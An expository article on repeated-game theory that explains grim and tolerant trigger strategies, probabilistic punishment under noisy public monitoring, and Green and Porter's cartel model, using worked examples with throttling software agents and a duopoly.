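# Trigger strategies and probabilistic punishment under noisy monitoring

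## The problem of punishing on uncertain evidence

A trigger strategy is a rule for keeping an agreement that no court or other outsider enforces. Each party keeps to the agreement until it sees a specified sign of cheating, then stops cooperating, either for a fixed time or for good. Economists developed the idea largely to explain cartels, whose members cannot sue one another for undercutting the agreed price. They have since applied it to business partnerships, suppliers and their customers, informal insurance, and trading platforms such as eBay.

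When the market price falls, a cartel member may not know whether a rival has secretly offered discounts or demand was weak that month. Game theorists call this kind of unreliable evidence imperfect or noisy monitoring. If the members retaliate whenever the price falls, they will sometimes punish firms that kept their word, but if they never retaliate, they will have no way to deter cheating. One response is probabilistic punishment, in which the parties retaliate after a bad sign with a probability they choose in advance.

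### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two software agents from different firms share an online service that can handle only a limited number of requests in each period. The agents agree to throttle, or limit, the requests they send. An agent complies when it stays within the agreed limit and cheats when it exceeds it. Each cell of the table lists agent A's payoff for one period, then agent B's.

| | B complies | B cheats |
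|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A cheats** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If only one player cheats, it takes the capacity its partner left free and earns 3, while the partner's requests stall and the partner earns −1. If both cheat, the service clogs and both earn 0.

Whatever B does, A earns more by cheating, getting 3 instead of 2 if B complies and 0 instead of −1 if B cheats. B faces the same choice, so if each agent looks after only its own payoff for this one period, both will cheat and earn 0 each, when they could have earned 2 each by complying. This game is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cheating is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither side can gain by changing its own action alone. *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (Wolitzky, 2024) uses the same payoffs for two business partners who each choose between effort and shirking.

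Two quantities from the table will recur. R is the payoff per period when all comply, here 2, and g is the extra payoff from cheating for one period, here 3 − 2 = 1.

### Why a later punishment can hold an agreement together

The agents in the example are in a repeated game, in which the same parties interact over and over and can base what they do now on what happened before. How much that matters depends on how much they care about later periods. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a party puts on a payoff one period from now relative to the same payoff today. It can reflect impatience or the chance that the relationship survives into another period. The agents have δ = 0.95, so a payoff 14 periods away counts for about half of what it would count for now.

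To compare streams of payoffs, theorists use the discounted average

(1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …),

where u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on are the payoffs in successive periods. The factor (1 − δ) in front keeps the scale the same as in the table: an agent that earns 2 in every period has an average of exactly 2.

Suppose first that each agent can see exactly what the other did, which is called perfect monitoring. Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971) supplied the classic strategy for this case. The parties comply as long as everyone has complied. After any deviation, they return permanently to the equilibrium of the one-period game. Later writers call this grim trigger. In the example, both agents throttle until one fails to, after which neither throttles again.

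An agent that complies for ever averages R. An agent that cheats gets R + g once and then 0 for ever, which averages (1 − δ)(R + g). Compliance therefore pays if

R ≥ (1 − δ)(R + g), or equivalently δ ≥ g / (R + g).

With R = 2 and g = 1, the threshold is one third, well below the agents' discount factor of 0.95. Complying yields an average of 2 per period, while cheating yields 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. The threshold rises with the gain from cheating relative to the payoff from mutual compliance. In the version in Levin's *Repeated Games II* (2006), mutual compliance yields only 1 and lone cheating yields 2, so δ must be at least one half.

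A threat deters only if the parties would carry it out. Grim trigger passes this test because its punishment is an equilibrium of the one-period game, so an agent that expects its partner to stop throttling does best to stop too. Friedman claimed only that his strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the whole repeated game, but Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, point out that they also meet this stricter standard of credibility. No harsher punishment exists in the throttling game, because an agent that always cheats earns at least 0 whatever its partner does.

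The argument works only if the agents' contract has no known final period. If they know that it ends after period 100, neither can be punished later for cheating in period 100, so both cheat then. Since they will cheat in period 100 whatever happens earlier, neither can deter cheating in period 99 by threatening to retaliate, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Fudenberg and Maskin give this as the classic case in which a fixed end removes cooperation altogether, although they add that people in experiments often cooperate when the end is known but distant.

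Even when the condition on δ holds, it does not guarantee cooperation. Both agents cheating in every period, regardless of what has happened, is also an equilibrium at any level of patience. The condition shows when an agreement to cooperate can hold, but the agents still have to settle on one. Laboratory evidence fits this reading. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools experiments in which cooperation was more likely when theory allowed it, but many subjects still did not cooperate.

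Under perfect monitoring, the severity of grim trigger does not lower the players' payoffs, because nobody cheats and so nobody carries out the punishment. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, complained that because the punishment is never observed in such models, a successful cartel may be hard to tell apart from ordinary competition in market data. They attributed this problem to the assumption of certainty, and argued that with noisy information even parties that comply perfectly will go through episodes of punishment.

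### An alarm and its two errors

Now neither agent can count the other's requests. If the service issues an overload alarm, both agents see it at the end of the period. Other customers' traffic sometimes overloads the service even when both agents have throttled as agreed. The alarm sounds with probability 0.05 in a period when both comply and 0.45 when one of them cheats.

The first of these numbers is the false-alarm rate, a, and the second is the detection rate, b. In any period, the alarm sounds with probability a = 0.05 if nobody cheats and stays silent with probability 1 − b = 0.55 if somebody does.

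The strength of an alarm as evidence of cheating depends on the likelihood ratio, ℓ = b / a, which is how many times more likely an alarm is after cheating than after compliance. Here it is 0.45 / 0.05 = 9. Another alarm that caught 90 per cent of cheats but also sounded in 30 per cent of compliant periods would miss far fewer cheats, but its ratio would be only 3, so it would be weaker evidence each time it sounded. Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, calls the likelihood ratio difference the key measure of information for incentives. For an alarm like the first, this difference equals ℓ − 1, the proportional rise in the chance of an alarm when a party cheats, which here is 8.

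A likelihood ratio of 9 multiplies A's prior odds that B cheated by 9, which can still leave cheating unlikely. If A thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that B cheated this period, an alarm raises that chance to about 8 per cent. A would have to start at 10 per cent for an alarm to raise it to 50 per cent.

A's own earnings give it no more information about whether B cheated than the alarm does. Wolitzky explains that the table lists expected payoffs, so the −1 for complying while B cheats is an average. An agent's actual payoff in a period depends only on its own action and on whether the alarm sounded. In the example, a complying agent would earn 2.375 in a period without an alarm and lose 5.125 in a period with one, whether its partner or strangers caused the overload. These figures average 2 when alarms come 5 per cent of the time and −1 when they come 45 per cent of the time, as the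 table requires.

Both agents see the same alarm, so this is a case of public monitoring. The standard example is Green and Porter's cartel, in which each firm chooses its output privately and all firms then see one market price, which depends on every firm's output and a random shock to demand. Levin's other examples include a team whose members choose their effort privately and a firm whose customers observe a product's quality but not the care that went into it.

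Under private monitoring, each party sees a signal that the others cannot. In the cartel that George Stigler described in 1964, each firm knows only its own sales and has to guess whether a bad month was caused by a rival's hidden price cut. The agents would face the same problem if each saw only how many of its own requests the service had refused. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the difficulty of such games to the lack of common information. With a public alarm, the agents at least agree on whether it sounded, and therefore on whether a punishment is due.

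The agents still do not know whom to punish. Cheating by either one raises the probability of an alarm by the same amount, so an alarm is equally strong evidence against both. The only retaliation they have agreed on is to stop throttling, which hurts them both.

### What grim trigger does with a false alarm

The simplest way to adapt Friedman's strategy to this setting is to treat an alarm as if it were a defection. Both agents throttle until the first alarm, and neither throttles afterward.

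Under the rule, an agent that cheats for one period gains 1 but raises the chance of losing all future cooperation from 5 to 45 per cent. An agent averages about 1.03 per period if it complies and about 0.69 if it cheats once, so neither agent has a reason to cheat.

Even if neither agent breaks the agreement, a false alarm eventually ends it permanently. False alarms occur with probability 0.05 per period, so the first one takes 20 periods to arrive on average, and the odds are slightly better than even that it comes within 14. Cooperation has about an 8 per cent chance of surviving 50 periods and a chance below 1 per cent of surviving 100. If a period is an hour, the agreement lasts less than a day on average. Complying is therefore worth only 1.03, a little over half of the 2 that the agents would earn if they could see each other's requests.

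With the alarm, greater patience lowers the average payoff, whereas under perfect monitoring a higher δ only strengthened the agreement. Cooperation still lasts 20 periods on average however patient the agents are, but more patient agents give more weight to the zero payoffs in every period after it ends. Raising δ to 0.99 lowers the average payoff to about 0.34, and at 0.999 it is about 0.04. Wolitzky shows that it goes to 0 as δ approaches 1.

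A rule of retaliating only when cheating is the more likely explanation cannot deter cheating. If it did, neither agent would cheat, and each could work that out about the other. The prior probability of cheating would then be zero, no alarm could raise it, and every alarm would be false. An agent following the rule would therefore never punish, and its partner, knowing this, could cheat freely. Green and Porter drew the same conclusion about their cartel. No firm in the model ever breaks the agreement, and all of them know that a low price reflects weak demand. It is still rational for them to take part in the punishment, because a low price that had no consequences would leave every firm free to overproduce the next time.

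Real partners are less predictable than that, and an actual alarm may well be caused by cheating. But the agents have to choose their response before they know whether an alarm is false, and the same response applies either way. If they ignore every alarm, both cheat and get a payoff of 0. If they end cooperation permanently at the first alarm, both stay honest for about 20 periods and then also get 0. They therefore need a different response to an alarm.

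## How much punishment an alarm must carry

The agents can throttle until an alarm sounds and then hold a lottery whose result both see. With probability ρ they stop throttling for good, and otherwise they carry on as before. Wolitzky calls this rule tolerant grim trigger. Ordinary grim trigger, which ends the agreement at the first alarm, is the case ρ = 1, and ignoring every alarm is the case ρ = 0. The agents want the smallest ρ that still makes cheating unprofitable.

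### The smallest punishment that deters

Let V be each agent's average payoff per period while cooperation lasts. In the current period each agent earns R. Cooperation then continues unless a false alarm sounds, which has probability a, and the draw goes against the agents, which has probability ρ. Once punishment starts, both earn 0 for ever. The value of the agreement is therefore

V = (1 − δ)R + δ(1 − aρ)V.

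An agent that cheats for one period earns R + g in that period, but the alarm now sounds with probability b instead of a. It averages

(1 − δ)(R + g) + δ(1 − bρ)V.

Complying is at least as good as cheating if

(1 − δ)g ≤ δρ(b − a)V.

The left side is the gain from cheating, and the right side is the extra chance of punishment that cheating brings, multiplied by the value that punishment destroys. Checking a single period of cheating is enough, because an agent that has cheated once and escaped punishment faces the same choice in the next period.

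Every increase in ρ brings more false punishments and so lowers V. The agents do best with the ρ at which the two sides are equal. At that point δρV = (1 − δ)g / (b − a), and substituting this into the first equation gives

V = R − ag / (b − a) = R − g / (ℓ − 1).

In the example R = 2, g = 1 and ℓ = 9, so V = 2 − 1/8 = 1.875. The punishment probability is 0.05 / (0.95 × 0.4 × 1.875), or about 7 per cent. A false alarm leads to punishment once every 285 periods on average, which is about 12 days if a period is an hour. The agreement has a 70 per cent chance of surviving 100 periods. Under ordinary grim trigger the chance was below 1 per cent and the average payoff was about 1.03.

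The formula also shows that the agents should prefer the first alarm. The alternative alarm described earlier has a likelihood ratio of 3, so the best average payoff it can support is 2 − 1/2 = 1.5. It detects twice as many cheats as the first alarm, but the agents lose four times as much by relying on it.

### Why patience does not remove the loss

The discount factor does not appear in the formula for V because the required punishment, measured in today's payoffs, does not depend on it. Cheating gains an agent 1 today and raises the chance of an alarm by 40 percentage points, so each alarm must lower the agent's payoff by 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 on average to cancel the gain. Alarms also sound in 5 per cent of the periods in which both agents comply, so compliant agents lose an average of 0.05 × 2.5 = 0.125 per period, which is the gap between 2 and 1.875.

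Greater patience makes the punishment less likely but more severe. At δ = 0.95, an agent loses about 35.6 if all cooperation ends from the next period onward, so a 7 per cent chance of this is an expected loss of 2.5. At δ = 0.99 the loss is about 186, so a 1.3 per cent chance is enough. False punishments then occur about once in 1,485 periods, but the loss from each is about five times as large, and V is still 1.875.

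Economists usually credit this result to Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*. Their article separates the effects of lower interest rates, shorter periods and faster reporting of what happened. Earlier theory could treat these changes as one because they have the same effect on cooperation when monitoring is perfect. With a noisy alarm, their effects differ. Lower interest rates and shorter periods both make a party weigh the future more heavily, but a lower interest rate changes only δ. An alarm that covers half an hour will generally have different error rates from one that covers a full hour, and V depends on the error rates.

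*An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) had already shown that patience might not be enough. In its example, two partners share the proceeds of a project that either succeeds or fails. The probability of success is the sum of their efforts, up to a maximum of 1, and neither can see how hard the other worked. Each partner's cost rises with the square of their effort. At one level of cost the paper illustrates, each partner would earn about 0.36 if both chose the efforts that were best for them jointly, and about 0.27 in the equilibrium of the one-period game. No equilibrium of the repeated game gives them more than 0.30 each on average, however patient they are.

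The partners can reach 0.30 by working so hard that success is certain and reverting permanently to the one-period equilibrium after the first failure. This avoids false alarms, but the partners work harder than the project is worth. Radner and colleagues also found that full efficiency is impossible at every positive discount rate, however small, but possible when the partners do not discount the future at all.

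Their informal explanation also fits the throttling agents. When no party can see what another did, deterring each one requires a better future after a good signal than after a bad one. If both parties must be rewarded at the same time, the reward must be something both can have. The parties' average payoff must then be below the best outcome available, since otherwise there would be nothing better to offer after a good signal.

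### When the alarm is too weak

Suppose the alarm sounds in only 10 per cent of periods when an agent cheats and still in 5 per cent of periods when both comply. The likelihood ratio falls to 2. The formula gives V = 1, but the required punishment probability is 0.05 / (0.95 × 0.05 × 1), or about 1.05. A probability cannot exceed 1, so no punishment is severe enough. Even if the first alarm always ends cooperation, an agent who cheats gains 0.05 on the averaged scale and expects to lose just under 0.049, so both agents cheat and earn 0.

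Slightly more patient agents would avoid this failure. At δ = 0.96 the required probability is about 0.83, and the agreement is worth 1 per period. Patience therefore affects whether an agreement is possible, but not what the best agreement of this kind is worth once one is possible. With the original alarm, the agents need a δ of at least about 0.57, compared with one third when they can see each other's requests.

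Some alarms cannot sustain cooperation, however patient the players are. If g / (ℓ − 1) is at least R, false punishments cancel the entire gain from cooperation. In the example, this happens when ℓ is 1.5 or less, so an alarm that sounds in 5 per cent of compliant periods must sound in more than 7.5 per cent of periods with a cheat for any lottery of this kind to work.

### Rare and permanent, or frequent and short

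After an alarm, the agents could stop throttling for K periods and then resume, instead of ending cooperation permanently. This removes a fraction 1 − δᴷ of the agreement's value, whereas a lottery over permanent punishment removes a fraction ρ on average. The two have the same effect on incentives when 1 − δᴷ = ρ.

In the example, the punishment needs to take away about 7 per cent. One period without cooperation takes away only 5 per cent, so both agents would cheat even if it followed every alarm. Two periods take away 9.75 per cent, which deters cheating, but the excess falls on agents that complied and lowers V to about 1.83. The agents can remove the excess by using the two-period punishment after only 72 per cent of alarms, which brings V back to 1.875. They could also stop cooperating for one period after every alarm and then, at the end of each punishment period, draw at random to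 decide whether to continue for another, with a probability of about 30 per cent.

| Response to an alarm | Average payoff V | Average payoff from the start of a punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for good, with certainty | 1.03 | 0 |
| Stop for good, with probability 7% | 1.875 | 0 |
| Stop for one period, with certainty | Cheating pays | – |
| Stop for two periods, with certainty | 1.83 | 1.65 |
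| Stop for two periods, with probability 72% | 1.875 | 1.69 |
| Stop for one period, then 30% chance of each further period | 1.875 | 1.74 |

The last column includes both the punishment and the cooperation that follows it. The rules that yield 1.875 differ greatly in how often they punish. Permanent punishment at 7 per cent begins once in 285 compliant periods, and two-period punishment at 72 per cent begins about once in 28. Both reduce a compliant agent's average payoff by the same amount.

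No rule that has the agents always act alike can do better than 1.875. Wolitzky explains that under such a rule the two agents always have the same prospects, which range from 0 to some best value V. Incentives depend only on how far an agent's average prospects fall after an alarm. A lottery between V and 0 can produce any fall the agents need, so a more elaborate punishment adds nothing. Rules that treat the agents differently offer little help with this alarm. If an alarm led the agents to shift value from A to B, A would have a stronger reason to comply, but B would have a reason to cause alarms. If the alarm indicated which agent had probably cheated, they could shift value without losing any, for instance by having that agent pay a fine to the other.

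The alarm in the example either sounds or stays silent. When the signal is a price or a measured load, the parties must also decide how bad a reading has to be to count as an alarm, and that threshold determines both a and b.

### Why both parties must see the draw

Every rule in the table that relies on a probability needs public randomization, a random draw that all parties observe. If each agent instead drew its own number privately after an alarm and stopped throttling for good with probability 7 per cent, exactly one would stop in about 13 per cent of cases. The other would keep throttling and earn −1 per period until it worked out what had happened.

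Private draws would also give each agent an excuse to cheat. An agent that stopped throttling could claim that its draw had triggered a punishment, and its partner could not check. With a public draw, both agents know whether a punishment is due, so they can start and end it together without guessing what the other will do.

The agents could base the draw on a three-digit number that an outside body publishes every hour, and punish if the number after an alarm is between 000 and 070. That range contains 71 of the 1,000 possible numbers. Seventy would be slightly too few, because the required probability is a little above 7 per cent and a lower one makes cheating profitable. The number must also come out after the agents have acted. If they knew in advance that the next number would not trigger punishment, they could cheat safely in that period.

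When the parties have no such source, they can use a punishment of fixed length. The agents would then use the two-period rule without a lottery and lose about 0.17 per period to false alarms instead of 0.125, because they have to punish in whole periods.

### Punishing parties known to be innocent

Like the firms in Green and Porter's cartel, agents that follow any of the rules that work only ever punish each other when both know that neither has cheated. They cannot escape this by designing a cleverer rule. A theorem in Wolitzky's *Topics in Repeated Games*, from a course at MIT (2024), covers every Nash equilibrium of every repeated game. It limits the gain from any deviation that an equilibrium can deter to the square root of

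δ / (1 − δ) × detectability × variance of the party's payoff in equilibrium.

Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. With a noisy alarm, an equilibrium can deter a profitable deviation only if parties sometimes receive lower payoffs even when everyone complies. Perfect monitoring does not require this because cheating produces a signal that compliance never produces, which makes detectability infinite.

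One way to try to cap the total harm is to limit the chance that an innocent party is ever punished. Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, study players who agree to choose their actions at random in fixed proportions. Each player sees which actions the others took, but not the proportions they were using. The players run a statistical test on the record and punish permanently when the evidence of a deviation is strong enough. In one version, the test keeps the probability of a false punishment below a chosen limit over the whole infinite game.

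The first version caps the chance of false punishment over the whole game, but it deters only stationary deviations, in which a player switches to different proportions and keeps to them. The resulting agreement is a Nash equilibrium but fails the stricter test of credibility that Friedman's strategies pass. The second version tests each block of periods separately. It deters deviations of any kind and passes the stricter test, but it does not cap the chance of false punishment over the whole game.

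The throttling game suggests why the two aims conflict. Under the 7 per cent rule, every compliant period carries the same small risk of ending the agreement, so a false punishment is certain eventually. If the agents capped the total risk at, say, 5 per cent, the risk in later periods would have to shrink toward zero. The threat of punishment would weaken too, and at some point an agent could profit by cheating for a single period.

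### Why the agents do not simply forgive

Suppose the draw has just triggered punishment, and agent A proposes that they ignore it and keep throttling. Both agents know that nobody cheated, and both would average 1.875 instead of 0 if they kept throttling, so B seems to have no reason to refuse.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, raise this objection even against the punishment of actual cheats. They argue that parties who can talk after a deviation are unlikely to carry out a punishment that hurts them both, because the same ability that let them reach a good agreement at the start would lead them back to it. They therefore propose the further requirement that an equilibrium be weakly renegotiation-proof, meaning that no situation that can arise under it is better for everyone than another.

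As long as the throttling agents always act alike, their prospects are equal, so a situation that is better for one is better for both. Every punishment that lowers their prospects therefore fails this requirement. The only rule of this kind that meets it is to cheat in every period.

If the agents could see each other's requests, they could meet the requirement by punishing only the cheater. After A cheated, A would throttle for a period while B did not. A would earn −1 and B would earn 3, so B would not want to call off the punishment. At δ = 0.95, one such period is enough to deter A from cheating and to make A accept the punishment. The shared alarm rules this out because it does not show which agent to punish.

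A partial reply is that forgiveness doesn't help the agents if they expect it. At the smallest effective ρ, the threat only just cancels the gain from cheating, so even a small chance that the agents will waive the punishment makes cheating profitable. They could compensate by raising ρ. If they expected to waive half of all punishments, for example, doubling ρ to 14 per cent would bring the chance of punishment after an alarm back to 7 per cent. But if they expected to waive every punishment, no ρ would deter cheating, and there would be no cooperation to return to after the next alarm.

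This explains why the agents would want to commit in advance, but it does not show that they would refuse A's proposal once the alarm had sounded. A could ask for a one-time exception. To have a reason to refuse, B would have to believe that accepting now would change what both of them expected after later alarms. Farrell and Maskin accept that history can matter to some extent, because if past events had no effect on behaviour, no threat could work and repetition could not support cooperation.

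In *Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1993) treat a party's objection to a punishment with a low payoff as credible only if some other self-enforcing agreement never leaves any party with so low a payoff, whatever happens. An agreement that is better now but could later leave someone with a payoff that low does not count.

By this standard, the last column of the table matters even though the average payoffs are equal. An agent facing permanent punishment can reasonably object that the two-period rule also deters cheating and never leaves anyone with prospects below 1.69. An agent facing the last rule in the table has no such objection, at least if the agents must always act alike. To deter cheating, an alarm has to lower their prospects by about 0.13 on the averaged scale. Those prospects can never exceed 1.875, so every rule that deters cheating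 must sometimes lower them to 1.74 or less. If the agents can talk to each other, this is a reason to choose short punishments that follow most alarms over permanent ones that follow few alarms.

The parties can also punish the proposal itself. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* models the talks directly by adding a stage at the end of each period in which one player may get the chance to propose a new plan. The other players can treat an improper proposal as a deviation, punish the player who made it and reward the player who turned it down. The paper compares this with rewarding someone who exposes a bribe that would have benefited both sides. This response would have an advantage over the throttling agents' response to an alarm, because they can both see who asked for the punishment to be waived but cannot tell who caused an overload.

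## Setting the trigger level and the length of punishment

A cartel that retaliates whenever the market price falls below a fairly high level will often punish its members for weak demand. If it retaliates only when the price is very low, a member who overproduces a little will hardly change the chance of retaliation. In Green and Porter's model, the cartel chooses the threshold and the length of the punishment together.

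### Stigler's secret price cuts

In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) assumed that the few firms in a concentrated industry want to collude to maximize their joint profits. He used the difficulty of policing an agreement to explain why collusion is impossible among many firms and works much better in some markets than in others. He treated policing as a problem in the theory of information. Where new firms could not enter, he thought the main threat to a cartel was a member secretly cutting its price.

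*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares a cartel member to someone playing dice against an opponent who may be using an unfair die. Losing 20 rounds out of 50, when chance would give about 15, could be bad luck, but losing 400 out of 1,000 is too many to be chance, and a sensible player would have left the game by then. A cartel member that loses sales must likewise judge whether it was unlucky or its rivals cheated.

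Green and Porter studied the same problem as Stigler but interpreted price wars differently. In their model, a cartel that is working as its members intended produces prices that fall sharply, stay low for a while and then recover. The traditional reading of this pattern is that somebody cheated and the cartel broke down before forming again. Some economists concluded from that reading that regulators need not intervene in such industries, because competition was already defeating the attempts to collude.

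### The model

Green and Porter describe an industry with four features:

- It is stable over time, so that firms can form accurate expectations about one another.
- Firms choose only how much to produce. They sell identical products and cannot divide the market by region, which means that they have no way to punish one firm without punishing the rest.
- Everything except each firm's own output is public, including the other firms' costs, and all firms see the same market price.
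- The price is an imperfect guide to what the firms did, because it also depends on a demand shock that nobody observes.

The last condition excludes some well-known cartels in which monitoring is perfect. If firms have divided a country into territories, each will quickly notice a rival selling in its own. If they take turns to win contracts at sealed-bid auctions, everyone can see who bid low out of turn.

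In the model, the firms agree on a reduced output for normal periods and on a trigger price. If the market price falls below the trigger in a normal period, they all switch to their Cournot outputs for a fixed number of periods, regardless of the price in the meantime, and then return to the reduced output. Cournot outputs are the equilibrium of the one-period game, meaning that no firm could earn more in a single period by changing only its own output. They correspond to mutual cheating in the throttling example.

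Green and Porter assume that firms agree on these terms explicitly. They think a tacit agreement is logically possible but unnatural for a rule this complicated.

To calculate what the agreement is worth, let π be a firm's expected profit in a normal period and π_C its profit at Cournot output. F is the chance that the price falls below the trigger when everyone complies, which makes it the false-alarm rate for this signal. K is the length of the price war. (Green and Porter count T periods from the fall in price to the return of normal output, so their war lasts T − 1 periods.)

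Let S be the total discounted gain from colluding instead of always producing Cournot output. In a normal period the firm gains π − π_C. With probability 1 − F the next period is also normal, and S is available again one period later. With probability F a war begins, the gain is zero for K periods, and S is available again K + 1 periods later. Therefore

S = (π − π_C) + δ(1 − F)S + δᴷ⁺¹FS,

and solving for S gives

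S = (π − π_C) / (1 − δ + F(δ − δᴷ⁺¹)).

The average payoff is V = π_C + (1 − δ)S. Longer wars and more frequent false alarms both raise the denominator of S, which reduces V.

A firm that produces slightly more than its share earns a little more now and makes a war slightly more likely. If π′ is the extra profit per extra unit of output and F′ is the rise in the probability of war per extra unit, the agreement holds only if

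π′ = F′ × (δ − δᴷ⁺¹)S.

The last factor is the discounted value that a firm loses when a war begins. The equation is the model's first-order condition. The two sides must be equal because firms can adjust their output in either direction. If the right side were larger, each firm would produce less than its share to reduce the risk of war, and the agreed output would not be an equilibrium either.

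### A duopoly in numbers

Suppose two firms have no costs, and the market price is 300 minus their total output, plus a normally distributed shock with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20. (Green and Porter multiply the price by the shock, but adding it keeps the arithmetic simple.) If one firm produces 100, the other's expected profit from producing q is (200 − q)q, which is greatest at q = 100. Each firm's Cournot output is therefore 100. The expected price is 100, and each firm's expected profit is 10,000.

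The firms would earn the most together by producing 75 each, at an expected price of 150 and a profit of 11,250 each. They agree instead on 90 each, which gives an expected price of 120 and a profit of 10,800 each. A firm that cheats for one period does best by producing 105, which earns it 11,025, a gain of 225.

The firms choose a trigger price of 90. When both comply, this is 1.5 standard deviations below the expected price, so the price falls below it in 6.7 per cent of normal periods. As before, δ = 0.95.

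The first extra unit of output adds to a firm's profit at a rate of 30. It also lowers the expected price by 1, which raises the probability of war by about 0.65 percentage points. A war must therefore cost each firm 30 / 0.00648, or about 4,630 in discounted profit.

This requirement determines the length of the war through the formula for S. The term δᴷ⁺¹ must equal about 0.478. A war of 13 periods gives 0.488 and a war of 14 gives 0.463, so no whole number of periods gives exactly the required value. The firms can use a public draw that selects 13 periods with probability about 0.6 and 14 with probability about 0.4.

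As a check, δ − δᴷ⁺¹ averages 0.472 with this mixture, so S = 800 / (0.05 + 0.0668 × 0.472), or about 9,810. The loss from a war is 0.472 × 9,810, which is again about 4,630. The average profit is 10,000 + 0.05 × 9,810, or about 10,490. Subtracting the expected cost of false alarms, 0.0668 × 4,630 or about 310, from the normal profit of 10,800 gives the same figure. This expected cost corresponds to the 0.125 that the throttling agents lose to their alarm.

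The discounted average does not show how much of the time the firms are at war. A formula in Green and Porter's appendix gives the long-run share of normal periods as 1 / (1 + KF), which is about 53 per cent here. In the other 47 per cent the firms produce Cournot output, although neither has ever cheated. In Green and Porter's own illustration, a trade association publishes prices weekly, and a war starts after 2.5 per cent of normal weeks and lasts ten weeks, so the industry is at war only about a fifth of the time. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for a nineteenth-century American railway cartel.

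### Why the smallest cheat is the hardest to deter

The war may need to be longer than is necessary to deter the most profitable form of cheating, which is to produce 105. Three periods would be enough for that. The firm would gain 225 but would raise the probability of war by 16 percentage points, because the expected price would fall from 120 to 105, much closer to the trigger.

Smaller cheats require longer wars:

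| Extra output in one period | Gain | Rise in the chance of war | Shortest war that deters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 225 | 16.0 points | 3 periods |
| 10 | 200 | 9.2 points | 4 periods |
| 5 | 125 | 3.9 points | 7 periods |
| 1 | 29 | 0.7 points | 12 periods |

Each further unit that a firm overproduces adds less profit, because the firm has to sell its whole output at a lower price. It also adds more risk of a price war, because the trigger lies in the lower tail of the price distribution, where the density rises toward the middle. The first unit therefore has the highest gain relative to its risk, so a war long enough to deter that unit also deters all larger cheats.

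With a 13-period war, each firm would gain slightly by producing a fraction of a unit more than 90, and both would settle at about 90.1. With a 14-period war, they would settle at about 89.8. A real cartel would not care about such small differences, but a three-period war would not deter either firm from overproducing by several units at a time.

This ordering depends on the trigger level and the shape of the noise. Green and Porter's first-order condition covers only very small changes in output, so a designer has to check large changes separately. The throttling game did not need this check because an agent could only comply or cheat.

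### Moving the trigger

Levin describes the basic tension in choosing the two parameters. A lower trigger price means fewer punishments but a stronger temptation to cheat, while a longer punishment weakens the temptation at the cost of efficiency. The duopoly shows how these effects combine. Suppose the firms keep the target of 90 each and adjust the length of the war whenever they move the trigger:

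| Trigger price | False wars start in | War needed | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 40.1% of normal periods | 12.0 periods | 10,177 |
| 100 | 15.9% | 7.5 | 10,407 |
| 90 | 6.7% | 13.4 | 10,490 |
| 85 | 4.0% | 23.6 | 10,521 |
| 81 | 2.6% | about 74 | 10,542 |
| 80 | 2.3% | none is long enough | – |

(For lengths that are not whole numbers, the firms draw between the two nearest.)

Lowering the trigger price from 100 to 81 makes false price wars about six times rarer but nearly ten times as long, and on balance the firms earn more. A price below 81 is stronger evidence of overproduction than a price below 100, so the firms get more deterrence for each false war. With a trigger of 80, the price would fall below it so rarely that even a permanent return to Cournot output would not deter the firms from overproducing.

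A trigger as high as 115 starts a price war in two out of five normal periods, which leaves the agreement worth little. Firms then lose little by suspending it, so a war must last longer to deter cheating than it would at a trigger of 100, even though cheating is more likely to start one.

The firms can also adjust the trigger instead of using the public draw. If they want a price war of exactly 13 periods, they can raise the trigger from 90 to about 90.35, the level at which 13 periods is the right length. They can make this fine adjustment because the price can take any value, which was not possible with the overload alarm.

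### Porter's best agreement

So far the target of 90 has been arbitrary. In *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, a 1981 working paper published in a journal in 1983, Porter let the cartel choose its output, trigger price and length of war together. He found that the best output is generally higher than the monopoly output, which maximizes the firms' joint profit in a single period. A cartel would choose the monopoly output if it could see its members' outputs perfectly and they were patient enough. With noisy prices, the firms give up some profit in normal periods so that wars can be rarer or shorter.

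Near the monopoly output, firms can weaken the temptation to cheat with little loss of profit. When each firm in the duopoly produces 75, its marginal profit from raising its own output is 75. If both produce 76 instead, that marginal profit falls to 72, while each firm's profit falls only from 11,250 to 11,248. The firms in this example have to produce more than 75 each, because at δ = 0.95 no combination of trigger price and price-war length makes that output an equilibrium.

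In the best agreement of the kind Porter studied, each firm produces about 83.5, and all firms return permanently to Cournot output once the price falls below a trigger of about 97. The average profit is about 10,650. In 3.6 per cent of normal periods, the price falls below the trigger even though no firm has cheated, so collusion lasts 28 periods on average.

Permanent reversion is often best in other cases too. *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2005) quotes at length a 1992 survey by David Pearce, which reports that Porter often found this. The result is awkward for a model meant to explain recurring price wars. In the example, temporary wars appear only if the cartel's members choose a less profitable rule or if something outside the model makes a permanent breakdown unattractive, such as the likelihood that the firms would agree to start again, which is the earlier objection from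 renegotiation. Short punishments reduce the duopolists' profits, though not the throttling agents' payoffs. With 90 each, a permanent war and a trigger of about 80.7 would yield about 10,544, or some 54 per period more than the rule with wars of 13 or 14 periods.

Porter also showed that the best total output never falls when the demand shock becomes more variable. In the duopoly, when the standard deviation of the shock rises from 20 to 30, each firm's best output rises from about 83.5 to about 90.7 and the average profit falls to about 10,315, which leaves the firms much closer to ordinary competition.

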